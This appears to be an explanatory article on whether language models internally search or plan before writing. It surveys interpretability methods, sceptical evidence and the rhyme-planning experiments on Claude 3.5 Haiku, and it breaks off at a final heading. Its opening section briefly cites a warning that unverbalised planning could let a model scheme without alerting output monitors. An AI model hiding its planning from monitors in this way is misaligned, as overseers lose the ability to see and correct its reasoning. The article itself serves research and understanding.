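# Do language models search over possible continuations before they commit to output?

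## What internal search would be, and how it can be looked for

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and one of these tokens is added to the text. Developers train the model mainly to predict the next token in a very large body of existing writing. They don't explicitly train it in this way to work out where a sentence is going. Models nevertheless finish rhymes and write programs whose opening lines only make sense given the closing ones, so the computation behind a token may well take into account text the model has yet to write.

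How it does so is in dispute. A network might generate several possible continuations internally, work out how each would turn out and pick the best, roughly as a chess player does. It might settle on a single destination and write towards it. Or it might have learned from its training text which next words tend to turn out well, without representing any destination. All three processes can produce the same sentence, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the network's internal computations instead of its output. Part of their motive is safety. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, warn that planning a model never puts into words could let it scheme without alerting the monitors that read its output.

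### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives a sequence of tokens, each at its own position. At every position the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. This vector initially encodes little more than which token is at that position. It then passes through a stack of layers, dozens in a large model, and each layer adds to it.

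A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions: for each position it computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, and adds a weighted mix of what it finds there. The other part, a small network known as an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately and transforms what is already present; Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, connect it with the recall of facts. Leaving out some rescaling, the vector after layer ℓ is

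$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell), \qquad h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

Because every layer adds to the stream, layer 30 can still use a result from layer 5. After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at the final position into one score per vocabulary token, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. One run through this whole process is called a forward pass. Ordinary code outside the network then draws a token according to the probabilities and appends it to the text, and the next forward pass begins.

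Attention in a language model only reaches backwards, so new tokens don't change the activations at earlier positions (the numbers the network computed there), which remain available to later positions. Suppose the network is writing rhyming verse. At the end of one line, it could compute the word that will end the next line and store it at the line break, where it can influence each new token through attention. Or it could work out the word afresh at every token. The text would look the same either way, but altering the activations at the line break would change the rhyme only if the network stored the word there. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) examines where planning information resides during the forward pass and whether it moves.

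Even with storage of this kind, a chain of steps in which each depends on the one before can be no longer than the stack of layers, however long the text, unless the model writes an intermediate result out as a token and reads it back in at the first layer. In a model with 40 layers, for example, layer 20 at a new position can read what earlier positions held after layer 19, but nothing that higher layers computed there. NicholasKees and janus (2022), in *Searching for Search*, conclude that a search algorithm with many serial steps cannot run inside a transformer's forward pass. They add that layers do not share weights, so if a search needs to evaluate positions at several stages, training has to build the evaluation mechanism separately for each stage. Neither point rules out a shallow, wide search, in which the network handles several candidates in parallel in the same few layers.

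Training on next-token prediction can also reward preparation for later tokens. The error at a late position depends, through attention, on the activations at every earlier position, so training adjusts the computation at each position partly to improve later predictions. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two ways that information useful for a later token can already be present at an earlier position. In pre-caching, the network computes something because it will help a later prediction, even though it doesn't help the present one. Under the "breadcrumbs" hypothesis, the features that best serve the present prediction also happen to serve later ones. Even pre-caching doesn't have to involve search, because the network may prepare a single fact without considering alternatives.

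### Search inside and outside the forward pass

AI systems built around language models can search. A user can ask a model to list ten options, rate them and name the best. A model can do much the same unprompted in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before an answer. A program can sample a hundred answers and keep the one that scores highest on some test. More elaborate systems put a language model inside Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm that grows a tree of possible moves, explores the promising branches further and passes the results back to the root. *Seer* (2026), a work on small research agents, describes one such system, RAP, in which the language model both proposes steps and predicts what they would lead to. In each case, the comparison happens in written text or ordinary code, over many forward passes, and an observer can inspect it.

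Chess engines show the same division clearly. Leela Chess Zero, a leading engine, uses a neural network to guide a Monte Carlo tree search. Part of that network, the policy network, takes a single board position and returns a probability for each legal move in one forward pass. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off the tree search and studied only the policy network, so any look-ahead had to be something the network had learned to do by itself.

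Some cases fall in between. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) describes a training method that unrolls a model's hidden states several steps ahead without committing to visible tokens. A model trained this way has room for look-ahead by design. Nobody builds this into an ordinary language model, so experiments are needed to find out whether training produced anything similar.

A forward pass does not seem to be a search merely because the model scores the whole vocabulary and usually outputs the best token. The scores can come straight from patterns in the preceding text, without any computation of what would follow each candidate token. A reader argued under *searching for searching for search*, a 2024 essay that replies to NicholasKees and janus, that this scoring already makes every forward pass a search. The essay's author answered that a model can generate a single distribution over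 next tokens without searching.

### Look-ahead, planning and search

Look-ahead means computing information about later steps and using it to choose the current one. Information about later steps doesn't count as look-ahead unless the model uses it this way. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. An observer with access to its activations could probably predict many tokens ahead, yet counting in twos requires no planning.

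Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) divide planning into two stages in *What's the Plan?*. Forward planning creates a representation, at an early position, of a word that is to come later. Backward planning uses that representation to produce the words in between. Hanna and Ameisen set stricter, causal conditions for both stages. The representation must cause the model to output the later word or idea, and it must also cause the model to write a context that the later word fits. In one of their examples, "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin when it processes "Texas", and that representation may be why it outputs "Austin" two tokens later. This would be forward planning but not backward planning, because the model would have written "is" anyway. In another, "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word should be "an" if the model is going to say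 "accountant" and "a" if it is going to say "bookkeeper", so the model has to use the later word to choose the article.

Search needs more than one candidate, unlike a plan in this sense. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented within the system. Under this definition, whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it runs no algorithm to do so; a person searched through possible designs to produce it. A trained network could likewise be the product of a search without performing one itself.

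Turning this into something one can look for has proved awkward. NicholasKees and janus describe the familiar search algorithms as generating candidate solutions, evaluating them and using the evaluations to refine the set. *searching for searching for search* lists ten possible substeps, among them eliminating, comparing and merging options, and arrives at a definition of search so broad that its author calls it useless for finding search in a network. The essay's remedy is to look for the substeps separately. In that spirit, four marks make a workable test for search over continuations:

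1. The network represents several candidates.
2. It computes the consequences of each candidate.
3. It evaluates each of those outcomes.
4. Its choice causally depends on the comparison between them.

Any one of these alone is weak evidence. Several rhyme words may be active together because they sound alike. A network may look ahead, computing the consequences of one move and rating them as good, without comparing that move with any other. The essay borrows a distinction from the researcher Abram Demski between selection, which can try many options and take the best, and control, which produces only one. A thermostat, the standard example of control, turns the heating up or down by a fixed rule.

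A negative result on the four marks counts against one recognisable kind of search but leaves stranger kinds open. People often search over something other than finished solutions. A chess player looks for threats that any good plan must deal with, and someone lost in a maze may look for the chokepoints first. A network that did the same might hold no list of candidate continuations, and an experimenter who looked for one would find nothing. The line between search and rules of thumb is also blurred in principle, because a network with a fixed number of layers can only approximate an open-ended search, and would do so by combining many rules of thumb.

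### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the matter

Consider a choice between two options, A and B. Each has an immediate score, and each leads to two possible follow-ups.

| Option | Immediate score | First follow-up | Second follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Suppose that whoever chooses now will also choose the follow-up, and that only the value of the follow-up counts in the end. A greedy chooser compares 0.6 with 0.4 and takes A. A searcher notes that the best outcome after A is 0.5 and the best after B is 0.9, and takes B. (If an opponent chose the follow-up, the searcher would compare the worst cases, 0.3 and 0.2, and take A. What a search recommends depends on how it evaluates outcomes.)

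Someone could build a lookup table of the searcher's choices in many situations, where the entry for this situation is "B". The table contains no follow-ups, values or comparison, but it gives the same choice as the searcher in every situation it covers, so nobody could tell the two apart from their choices in those situations.

Testing a network on unfamiliar situations helps a little, since a plain lookup table has no entry for them. But a network that learned from the searcher's choices may have picked up some visible trait that options with good follow-ups tend to share, and this rule of thumb will often work in new cases. NicholasKees and janus grant that success on hard, novel problems makes it more likely that a network is searching, but they too hold that interpretability is needed to settle the question.

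Changing a system's internal values is a better test. Suppose an experimenter changes the searcher's stored value for B's second follow-up from 0.9 to 0.1 and leaves the input the same. The best outcome after B is now 0.2, so the searcher switches to A. The table has no such value to change. But the switch alone does not establish search, because another mechanism would respond in the same way. A system might recall the 0.9 ending from past experience and choose B because B leads there, without examining what comes after A. Erasing the remembered ending would change that system's choice too.

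Changing the value of the losing branch distinguishes the two. If the value of A's second follow-up rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the searcher switches to A, but the mechanism with the remembered destination still goes to B because it stores nothing about A's branch. Changing the model's choice by altering the rejected candidate is therefore much stronger evidence of search than changing it by altering the winner.

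### Tools for looking inside

The stored values in a real network are not labelled, so researchers first have to find the relevant ones. The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from a model's activations, such as the word that will end the line. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the information is present, but it may play no part in the output. The probe may also be detecting something that is only correlated with the property. NicholasKees and janus point out that a probe for "king safety" in a chess network could be responding to the number of pieces on the board. A sufficiently powerful probe may also work out the answer itself. One safeguard that Barez and colleagues describe is to train a second probe on random labels and see how much worse it does. Another is to delete the direction the probe found and check whether the model performs worse,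 though unchanged behaviour does not prove that the information was unused, since the network may hold a second copy. Probes alone could show that a network represents both A and B, but not that it weighs them against each other.

The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own unembedding matrix to the residual stream at a middle layer, as though the computation stopped there, and returns a ranked list of tokens. Applying it at each layer shows when a prediction takes shape. But middle layers may not encode information in the form that the last layer uses, so a variant called the tuned lens learns a correction for each layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the newer Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change at a given layer would shift the model's present and later outputs, averaged over a thousand prompts. This picks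 out words that the model is disposed to say at some point, not necessarily next. The Jacobian lens handles only concepts that fit in one token, and its readings are poor in the early layers. Readings from any lens are also only correlational, so the pattern a lens detects may not affect the output. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary by the company that develops the Claude models, compares this possibility to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. To rule it out, researchers have to swap one word's pattern for another's and check whether the output changes to match.

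Activation patching tests whether the activations at a particular position and layer affect the output. The experimenter runs the model on two similar inputs, a clean one and a corrupted one, then runs the clean input again with the activations at that position and layer replaced by those from the corrupted run. If the right answer becomes much less likely, the replaced activations held information that the output depended on and that differed between the two inputs. The result depends heavily on the choice of corruption. To detect look-ahead rather than shallow cues, Jenner and colleagues chose small changes to the board that altered the strong network's preferred move but hardly affected a weaker network. Patching clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether the information they hold is enough to restore the right answer. Patching in either direction can show where the information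 is, but the experimenter still has to work out what it is and what the network does with it. A null result may only mean that other parts of the network compensated.

Steering pushes the model towards a concept by adding a vector to its activations. Maar and colleagues take the mean activation at the end of lines that rhyme with one sound, subtract the mean for lines that rhyme with another, and multiply the difference by 1.5. They add the result at only one token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it, and let the model continue without further intervention. If the rhyme at the end of the next line changes, something at that one position influenced a word many tokens later. If the words leading up to the rhyme also change to suit it, there is backward planning as well. Steering takes little enough compute to try on many models. But it shows what a model does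 when steered, and a strong vector can create activations that never occur in normal use. Steering also installs a single target, so success doesn't show whether the unsteered model had compared that target with others.

Features and circuits come closest to describing the algorithm itself. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers train an auxiliary network to re-express a layer's activity as a small number of active features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. Hanna and Ameisen use a version called a transcoder, which takes an MLP's input and predicts its output. A circuit is a graph of which features strengthen which others on the way to the model's output. In the bookkeeping example, it might run from the words "financial records" to a feature for "accountant", then to a feature that promotes "a" or "an", and finally to the token "an". The experimenter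 can check the graph by setting a feature to zero or multiplying it by five. If a network searched, a good enough circuit should contain features for rival candidates, paths from each candidate to its consequences, and a place where the candidates' values are compared. Present methods fall somewhat short of this. A circuit usually explains one token on one input, the transcoder only approximates the part it replaces, and the analysis takes the attention weights as given, so it doesn't explain why the model attended where it did. If the model compared candidates in the attention weights, the graph could miss it.

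### Three views

Researchers have used these tools to argue for different views. The most sceptical view is that language models do not search. They rely on a very large number of rules of thumb learned in training, and the fixed computation behind each token is too limited to properly compare possible continuations. A middle view is that models plan without searching, by choosing a target word or idea early and writing towards it. The view most favourable to search is that training can produce networks that look ahead along several lines and compare where these lead, and that capable language models may do this before they output a token.

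## The case that language models do not search

Sceptics can accept that language models write text that is coherent from beginning to end, but they deny that the models do so by generating continuations and comparing them. Their arguments concern the time a model has for each token, what its training rewards, and how well a network can copy the results of search without searching. They also argue that finding a future word in a model's activations proves little about whether the model searches.

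### Fixed computation per token

Search normally takes longer on harder problems, but a language model runs the same stack of layers for every token, however hard the question. Attention does more work when the text is longer, but not when it is only harder. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, conclude that a system like this "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". Their example is asking a model whether a theorem follows from a given set of statements in first-order logic, with a yes or no answer. This problem is semi-decidable, which means that some procedures will eventually confirm any theorem that follows, but none of them always halts when the theorem doesn't follow. A model that answers in one token takes no longer over a deep theorem than over an obvious one, so it can't be working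 out the answer in every case. A chain of thought would give it more time, but Kambhampati and colleagues reply that this changes the task.

Some researchers argue that a language model is a vast and unreliable memory that responds to a request for a plan by retrieving something close to plans it has seen. They support this with tests on Blocksworld, a standard puzzle about restacking blocks in the right order. Given one worked example, GPT-4 solved 34% of 600 problems, but only 4% when the testers replaced the names of actions and objects with misleading ones. Claude 3 Opus, given no example, fell from 59% to zero. Conventional planning software would do equally well on both versions, because only the names differ. These scores are from models of 2023 and 2024 and do not show how current models would perform. They are also weaker evidence for retrieval than they appear, since misleading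 names could stop a model from representing the problem correctly, and no search can recover from that.

The argument from time correctly shows that no fixed amount of computation can solve every instance of a problem whose instances grow without limit, but it does not rule out small searches, and many searches are small. An exhaustive search with b options at each of d steps has b^d endings to examine, which is 27 for three options and three steps and 729 million for thirty options and six steps. A model with ten billion parameters performs roughly twenty billion arithmetic operations per token, so the smaller of these searches would take up a negligible part of its computation, provided that the model has enough layers for the steps that depend on one another.

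Constant time does not rule out search either. A chess engine given exactly 50 milliseconds for every move spends all of that time searching, then plays the best move it has found. Because of the deadline, it can't guarantee a correct answer, which search does not require, though "principled reasoning" may. Maar and colleagues reply similarly that people plan ahead as they speak even though their planning abilities are limited too, and that finding the next rhyme in a poem doesn't take much planning. Constant time therefore limits how large an internal search could be, but only experiments can show how much searching a model does within that limit.

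### What next-token training rewards

A network might have the capacity to look ahead but never learn to use it. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue that the usual way of training language models can cause this failure. They distinguish it from the more familiar problem of small errors accumulating as a model writes. A model that gets 1% of its tokens wrong has about an 87% chance of making at least one mistake in 200 tokens. But it may still have learned a good plan and only fail to carry it out, in which case a program that checks its output and backtracks could correct its mistakes.

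The test uses a star graph, in which several equally long branches leave one start node. Here is a small one with start node 7 and two branches.

```
      3 → 9 → 4
    ↗
  7
    ↘
      5 → 1 → 8
```

The model receives the graph as a list of edges in random order (1→8, 7→3, 9→4, 5→1, 7→5, 3→9) rather than as a drawing, followed by the start node, 7, and the goal, say 8. It has to write out the path 7, 5, 1, 8. The hard step is choosing 5 over 3, because the two branches have the same length and the node numbers are random, so nothing near the start distinguishes them. A model could follow both branches outwards and keep the one that ends at 8, which would be a small search. It could also start at 8 and trace the path back through 1 to 5, since each of these nodes has only one predecessor. Tracing back is look-ahead, but it doesn't involve competing candidates, so even a perfect score on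 this task would not establish that the model searches.

Developers normally train language models by teacher forcing. At each position in a training text, the model predicts the next token from the correct earlier tokens, whatever it would have written itself. In the example, this turns one problem into three:

| Node to predict | Part of the answer already shown | What is enough to predict it |
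|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | Trace the path back from 8 |
| 1 | 7, 5 | Find the edge that starts at 5 |
| 8 | 7, 5, 1 | Find the edge that starts at 1 |

The model can predict the 1 and the 8 without look-ahead, by looking up the edge that leaves the node it has just been shown. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. A network learns the shortcut quickly. It then predicts the later nodes correctly, so they no longer provide an error signal for learning to trace the path.

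The 5 is the only node left from which the model can learn to look ahead, and it provides a weak training signal. To predict it correctly, the network has to perform several operations in sequence, each on the result of the one before. If any operation is wrong, the output is no better than a guess, so a partly correct procedure does not reduce the error. With ten possible operations at each of four steps, there would be 10,000 possible sequences, and only one would lower the error. If the model still had to learn to predict the later nodes, it could learn the steps one at a time from them.

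Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two transformers, one from scratch and one already trained on text (GPT-2 Large), and a Mamba network, which has a different design. They trained each network on 200,000 graphs and tested it on new graphs of the same shape. The networks found the right path 48.5% to 49.8% of the time on the smallest graphs with two branches, about 20% of the time with five branches, and 8% to 10% of the time with ten. These are the rates one would get by picking a branch at random, even though the networks had fitted their training graphs perfectly. When given a randomly chosen first node, the networks followed that branch to its end in at least 95% of cases, whether or not it was the right one, as they would if they had learned the shortcut. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) presents the result as a counterexample to the idea that next-token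 prediction is enough to learn any task.

Two changes to the training reduced the difficulty. When the networks were trained to write the path backwards from the goal, so that each node followed from the one before, all three scored above 96% on the same graphs. The second change replaced the earlier part of the answer with dummy tokens during training, which removes the shortcut. GPT-2 Large then solved four of six graph shapes almost perfectly but failed completely on the other two, and the networks trained from scratch mostly failed. To succeed under this scheme, a network has to work out the whole path and store it before it produces the first node. During training, accuracy rose first on the nodes nearest the goal, as expected if the network was learning to trace the path back. A transformer can therefore do the look-ahead that the task needs, although it did not learn it under teacher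 forcing.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same thing happens with stories. Suppose a friend betrays the hero in the second chapter and turns out in the fourth to have been a double agent. A model in training reads about the betrayal before it has to predict the explanation, so it can learn to explain a betrayal after the fact without learning to plan one. They have not tested this, and they say it's unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text. There is some reason to doubt that it does. A partial solution to a star graph doesn't help a model predict the first node, but in ordinary writing a vague idea of what is coming often helps a little. For example, a model that has only the sound of the next rhyme can predict some of the words before it slightly better.

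The star graph result no longer holds. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) got small transformers to solve graphs with short branches, and larger models to solve graphs with somewhat longer branches. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that networks trained on next-token prediction can look beyond the next token when the task demands it. The remaining argument is that next-token training only weakly encourages look-ahead wherever a shortcut explains most of the text.

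### Imitating a searcher

A model that chooses as well as a system that searches may have learned only the results of that system's searches. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) showed how far this can go in chess. They took the positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, rate every legal move in each position. For each move, Stockfish searched for 50 milliseconds and returned only its estimate of the chance of winning. This produced 15.3 billion ratings, which would have taken a single machine more than 24 years to compute.

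The researchers then trained transformers to predict the rating from the position and the move alone. Suppose that a knight sacrifice wins by force. Stockfish finds the winning sequence and rates the sacrifice at 95%. The training data contain the position, the sacrifice and the figure of 95%, but not the sequence. Training adjusts the network until its output for this case comes close to 95%. Over billions of cases, the network picks up whatever features of a position tend to go with high ratings, perhaps an exposed king with two enemy pieces nearby. To play a game, a simple program runs the network once for each legal move a in the position s and plays the move with the highest predicted rating:

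$$\hat a(s) = \arg\max_{a}\, \hat Q_\theta(s,a)$$

The comparison between moves takes place in this outer program, and nothing outside the network examines what would happen after any of them.

The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, where a solution counted only if every move was right. Memorisation can't explain this, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes this as distilling a search-based algorithm into a transformer. The distillation was incomplete, though. In a tournament among programs, the network was rated 2299, while the version of Stockfish that had supplied its training scores was rated 2711.

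Something similar could be true of language models, since much human writing is the product of search. Published proofs leave out the failed attempts, and printed poems rarely show the rejected rhymes. A model trained on such texts could learn to produce similar results without searching. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general-purpose language model that Ruoss and colleagues tested for comparison, solved 66.5% of the chess puzzles from the written record of moves.

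But imitating a searcher well on new problems might require some search. Ruoss and colleagues say that their network plays without explicit search, but they mean that the program around it does not search. They did not look for search in the network's activations. They acknowledge that it could happen there, since a transformer may learn to carry out successive steps of an iterative computation in successive layers. In tests on networks with equal numbers of parameters, those with 2 and 4 layers solved 55% and 41% of puzzles, while those with 8, 16 and 32 layers all solved about 80%. These results would fit a shallow search spread over several layers, but they would fit equally well if deeper networks simply recognised more complicated patterns.

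In completely winning positions, the chess network sometimes switches from one winning plan to another and fails to win. Ruoss and colleagues attribute this to their training labels, which rated every forced checkmate 100%, whether it took three moves or five. A network that searched for checkmates would also have learned from those labels to rate them equally, so this weakness is not evidence against search. The chess result therefore leaves open whether the network searches, and Jenner and colleagues, who did examine activations, found look-ahead in those of Leela's policy network.

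### Readable is not planned

Several experiments seem to contradict the sceptics, because they recover future text from a model's activations. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) took the activation vector at one position in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, and transplanted it into a run on an unrelated prompt. For example, they could move the vector at the end of "Madison Square Garden is located in" to the end of "Tell me something about". If the model then continued with "New York City", the vector must have carried that information. The method worked best when the researchers replaced the unrelated phrase with ten vectors trained for the purpose. It then recovered the token after next more than 48% of the time, against 20.1% for a baseline that guesses each token from the one before it.

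This result shows less foresight than it may seem to. The model had received "New" as well as the transplanted vector before it had to produce "York". Pal and colleagues also drew their test cases from places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. Accuracy rose from 26% where the model had been least confident of its next token to 95% where it had been most confident. Stock phrases would produce this pattern, although accuracy was no higher for multi-token names, the obvious example of such phrases, than for other text. Pal and colleagues do not describe their finding as planning.

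In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small probes on the activations that models had computed by the end of a prompt, before writing any of the answer. In eight models with seven or eight billion parameters each, the probes predicted the length of the answer, the number of steps in a maths solution and the animal that would feature in a story. They also predicted which multiple-choice answer the model would give after explaining its reasoning, and whether a multiple-choice answer would be correct. The predictions were imperfect but clearly better than chance, and the probes also worked on other datasets for the same task. Dong and colleagues define response planning by whether probes can make such predictions.

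But much of this information can be inferred from the prompt. Anyone who reads a maths problem can guess roughly how many steps the solution will take. Whether an answer will be correct depends largely on how hard the question is, and no one thinks a model plans its mistakes. The chosen animal and the final multiple-choice answer are better candidates for a plan, because the model chooses them itself. Even so, the probe might be detecting an early leaning that has no effect on the text that follows. Hanna and Ameisen raise this objection with their example of counting in twos and the simpler case of a model that always outputs the same token. Bachmann and Nagarajan add that even where a probe recovers what a model will write, the plan may be a bad one.

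If future words can be present without planning, something else must put them there. The breadcrumbs hypothesis offers an explanation: they are by-products of predicting the present token. A model that is about to write "New" in answer to a question about Madison Square Garden may well represent New York as a whole, because that is how it arrives at "New". Wu and colleagues devised a way to measure how much preparation goes beyond this. Write θ_i for the parameters as used at position i, and ℓ_j for the error at position j. Ordinary training follows the sum

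$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j$$

The terms with j = i improve each position's own prediction. The terms with j > i encourage pre-caching, because they change the computation at position i to improve later predictions. Wu and colleagues removed the j > i terms, a method they call myopic training. A myopic model can still read its earlier activations, but it was never trained to store anything there for later use. The amount by which it does worse than an ordinary model therefore indicates how much pre-caching helps.

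The first test used an artificial task in which preparation clearly helps. The model reads a series of random numbers x and usually has to repeat the current one. With probability p, it must instead output a sum over the previous ten numbers, sin(10x₁) + … + sin(10x₁₀). The efficient method is to compute each sine when its number arrives and store it before it is needed. With p at 0.3, the ordinary model's error was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. Even with p at 0.01, when about nine in ten of the stored sines are never needed, the errors were 0.096 and 1.10. Probes found the sines at the positions where the efficient method would compute them. So next-token training does not generally prevent a network from preparing for later outputs.

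The results on ordinary text were different. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and measured cross-entropy, a standard measure of prediction error. The ordinary model scored 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40, while a model that could see only the current token scored 5.33. The myopic model therefore got about 94% of the ordinary model's benefit from earlier text. It predicted slightly better at the start of a passage, because it did not prepare for later tokens, but fell behind as the passage went on. For a small model on everyday prose, breadcrumbs explain most of what earlier positions contribute. This supports the sceptics' reading of the probe results, but not the stronger claim that models never prepare.

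How much myopic training hurts performance depends on the task and the model's size. When Wu and colleagues trained the same kind of network to multiply, the ordinary version got 99% of problems with a four-digit and an eight-digit number exactly right, while the myopic version got 26%. On ordinary text, myopic training hurt larger models more across the Pythia models tested, which ranged from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Those models are small by present standards, and they saw passages of only 64 tokens, too short for a distant plan to help much. The drop in performance also does not show what a model stores, or whether it ever stores a word it is writing towards.

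## The case that language models choose a target word and write towards it

A poet who needs a rhyme for "grab it" could draft several second lines and keep the best one, but it takes less work to choose "rabbit" first and then write a line that can end with it. On the middle view, language models do something like the second method. The model represents an end point early, and that representation makes some of the words leading up to it more likely and others less likely. The model never has to work out alternative lines. Maar and colleagues call this a "simpler, heuristic type of planning".

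This view rests mainly on an experiment with a single couplet. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the words "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" when it output the most likely token at each step.

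The model could have produced the rhyme by improvising, which would mean writing "His hunger was like a starving" without regard to the rhyme and only then looking for a word that fits both the sentence and the sound. Lindsey and colleagues expected to find this, so they looked for a circuit in which features for the rhyme and features for the meaning come together at the last word.

### Tracing "rabbit" back to the line break

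*Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), explains the method. The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, a variant in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and at every later one. The transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k\to\ell} a^{k}$$

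where a^k lists how active the features of layer k are, and W^{k→ℓ} contains what each of them writes into layer ℓ. Training rewards accurate estimates and penalises the use of many features at once. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.

Putting these features in place of the MLPs produces a replacement model that roughly copies the original. In tests on a smaller, 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The tests excluded tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence. So when the researchers study a particular prompt, they add a correction wherever the copy differs from the original, and they fix the attention weights at the values the original computed. The corrected copy gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, though it may compute that output differently.

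Fixing the attention weights also makes the direct effect of one feature on another easy to calculate. For a source feature s and a target feature t, it is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

Here a_s is the activation of the source, and w_{s→t} is the strength of the direct connections between the source and the target. If a "rabbit" feature had an activation of 4 and a connection of strength 0.5 to a feature that promotes saying "rabbit", it would add 2 to that feature's input. An attribution graph is the network of such effects, traced back from one output token. The full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so a program removes about nine in ten of the features and other nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. The researchers then read texts on which each remaining feature is active, label it, and group similar features by hand.

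Tracing "rabbit" back in this way showed that an important part of the circuit lay at the line break, before the second line had begun. Features at the word "it" activated features for rhymes with that sound. Those activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, which fed into features that make the model more likely to say "rabbit" at the end of the second line. The "rabbit" features appeared to be the ordinary ones that represent the word elsewhere, rather than features specific to planning.

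### Changing the target

An attribution graph describes the corrected copy, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on Haiku itself. They first kept the second line as far as "starving" and changed only the features at the line break. Without any change, the probability that the next word was "rabbit" was 81%, and "habit" had 19%. Suppressing the "rabbit" features, by setting them to minus ten times their normal activation, raised "habit" to 95%. Suppressing the features for the rhyme sound gave "jaguar" (35%) and "cobra" (21%), which fit the sentence but not the rhyme. When they also injected features for rhymes with "ee", the most likely word became "chimpanzee", at 42%.

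The researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a "green" feature taken from another poem, repeating this at one token after another. The probability of "green" rose only when they intervened at the line break.

To find out whether the target also influenced the words before it, the researchers computed a second graph for the word "like". The "rabbit" features at the line break were active there too, and they strengthened features for comparisons that end in a noun. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which contains no comparison. This meets Hanna and Ameisen's definition of backward planning, and they took their two causal conditions from this experiment.

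The researchers then let the model write the entire second line after each intervention, 500 times over. The figures in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* include these:

| Change at the line break | Most common last words |
|---|---|
| None | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | it 30%, several others at 1% each |
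| Suppress both, inject "green" | green 73%, sheen 3%, red 2% |
| Suppress the rhyme sound, inject "ee" | glee 14%, see 5% |

Most of the lines ended in the injected word, and the model usually built a sensible sentence around it. But suppressing "rabbit" also made "habit" less common, perhaps because the features for the two words overlap, so the model did not simply fall back on "habit". If the other endings had taken over the share of "rabbit" in proportion, "habit" and "it" would both have risen to about 44%, but only "it" did. Around a third of the lines ended in "it", as in "he just had to have it", whether or not the researchers suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit", so those lines do not seem to have depended on either target.

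In a broader test, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green" on a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". One line they list as a success ends in "a timid hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

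### Beyond one model and one kind of text

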